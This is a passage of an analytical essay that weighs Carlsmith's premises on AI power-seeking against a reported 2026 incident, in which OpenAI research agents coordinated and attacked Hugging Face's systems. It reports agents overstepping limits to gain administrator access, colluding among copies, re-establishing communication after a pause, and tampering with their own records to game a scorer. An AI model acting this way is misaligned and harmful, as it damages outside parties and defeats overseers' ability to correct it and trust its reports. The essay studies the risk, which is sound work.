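Ordinary workplaces also have impossible tasks and poorly separated computer systems, and premise 4 is about how AI systems behave in the situations they actually meet. The faulty test explains why the agents had a motive and an opportunity, but not why so few held back. METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access, but ethical doubts rarely changed the agents' behavior. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried.

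Some of the agents' behaviour fits the theory of instrumental convergence less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and sometimes end their runs, because the results would help other agents. Bostrom had allowed for this when he wrote that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. One researcher suggested to METR the simpler explanation that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

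The agents' cooperation is relevant to premise 5, that power-seeking disempowers almost all of humanity. Aschenbrenner had doubted that premise because he expected powerful AI systems to keep each other in check. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were exchanging messages before the attack quickly joined it. But about 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, so their cooperation is poor evidence about how rival companies' systems would treat each other.

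### A trillion dollars and a short pause

Premise 4 requires more than $1 trillion of damage, and the July attack caused far less. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the attackers gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. Even if the incident had cost $100 million, a figure invented for comparison, 10,000 such incidents would have been needed to reach the threshold.

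The attack also doesn't fit premise 4 because the premise is about deployed systems, and the research model behind most of the attack was not meant for release. OpenAI was only testing it. Soares had argued that Carlsmith's premises leave out systems that start acting in the world before anyone decides to deploy them. The attack is a reason to assign that route a higher probability, and any increase must be added to the 9.9%.

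Carlsmith doubted premise 5 mainly because people might correct the problem after a disaster, so OpenAI's response is evidence about that premise. OpenAI had several chances to correct the problem before the attack. Its technical report describes agents using a shared system to communicate in May and causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

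After the outage, OpenAI paused several tests, worked on the security flaw and wiped the agents' messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to communicate, and four days after the restart they were attacking Hugging Face. Carlsmith had worried that people would fix the visible failure but not the underlying tendency, which is roughly what happened. A pause is good evidence of correction only if the developer uses it to find out why the systems misbehaved and doesn't restart the tests until the misbehavior has stopped.

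Hugging Face did better. It detected the attack and locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. It reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But most of the agents had already stopped on 12 July, all at about the same time, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face might have found the attack harder to contain if those agents had kept going.

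OpenAI later deactivated the research model and gave outside investigators unredacted transcripts. These are encouraging signs, but the agents had made the investigation easier by rarely trying to deceive people, although they tampered with their own records in at least 7% of the transcripts, in small and obvious tests aimed at the scorer. A system that caused $1 trillion of damage would probably be more capable, and it might hide its actions from people too. But governments would respond to a disaster of that size much more forcefully than anyone responded to this incident.

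### What the new evidence does to the number

The July attack gives a modest reason to raise the probability of premise 3, because a publicly available model took part after ordinary training. How much to raise it depends on how the behaviour arose, which METR was not asked to investigate. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the cause. The probability should fall if a small change to training removed the behaviour for good, and rise if the behaviour kept returning in forms that were harder to detect.

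If a reader gives each of the first two premises 95%, raises premise 3 to 50% and keeps Carlsmith's other credences, her total is 11.1%. A second reader might agree on the first two premises but leave premise 3 at 40%, because he blames the test for most of what happened, and lower premise 5 to 30%, because the later response impressed him. His total is 6.7%. The first reader's view of premise 3 seems better supported, but most of the increase in her estimate still comes from the first two premises, and the attack adds only about two percentage points.

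Doubling Carlsmith's revised estimate of above 10% because the first two premises now look true would be a mistake, since he may already have raised his credences in them when he made the revision in 2022. With his other credences unchanged, even certainty in both premises gives just under 10%, so unless he was rounding or including catastrophes outside the six premises, he must also have raised at least one of the later credences.

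The 2022 figure is also a poor guide to what he thinks now. He wrote in 2023 that the superforecasters' answers had lowered his estimate somewhat, and the attack came three years later. He has since changed jobs and, according to Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith*, works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its AI model, Claude. That gives him an interest that is relevant to any new number he publishes, though it doesn't show whether the number would be too high or too low.

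### Why a derivation makes the evidence matter less

Imagine two people who disagree about whether advanced AI systems will tend to seek power unless their designers prevent it. One thinks this almost follows from what planning is, and gives it a probability of 99%. The other gives it 40%. Both think something like the July attack is three times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. After the attack, the first person's credence should rise to 99.7% and the second person's to 67%.

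The lack of examples in 2023 would have affected them just as unequally. If both thought this lack half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the first person's credence would have fallen from 99% to 98%, and the second person's from 40% to 25%. The first person might not have changed her credence at all, because she could say that the systems of the time were not yet good enough at planning. Some of Hadshar's interviewees reasoned similarly. One guessed that conceptual arguments made up 60% of the case and examples 40%, and another agreed that the abilities of current systems were not very important to their view.

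A sound derivation doesn't need measurements to support it, just as nobody needs to measure triangles to check that their angles add up to 180 degrees. But whether real systems meet the assumptions behind the derivations of power-seeking is an empirical question. For someone who accepts such a derivation, the most important news from July is that AI agents can now plan together for days and that their scruples seldom stopped them.
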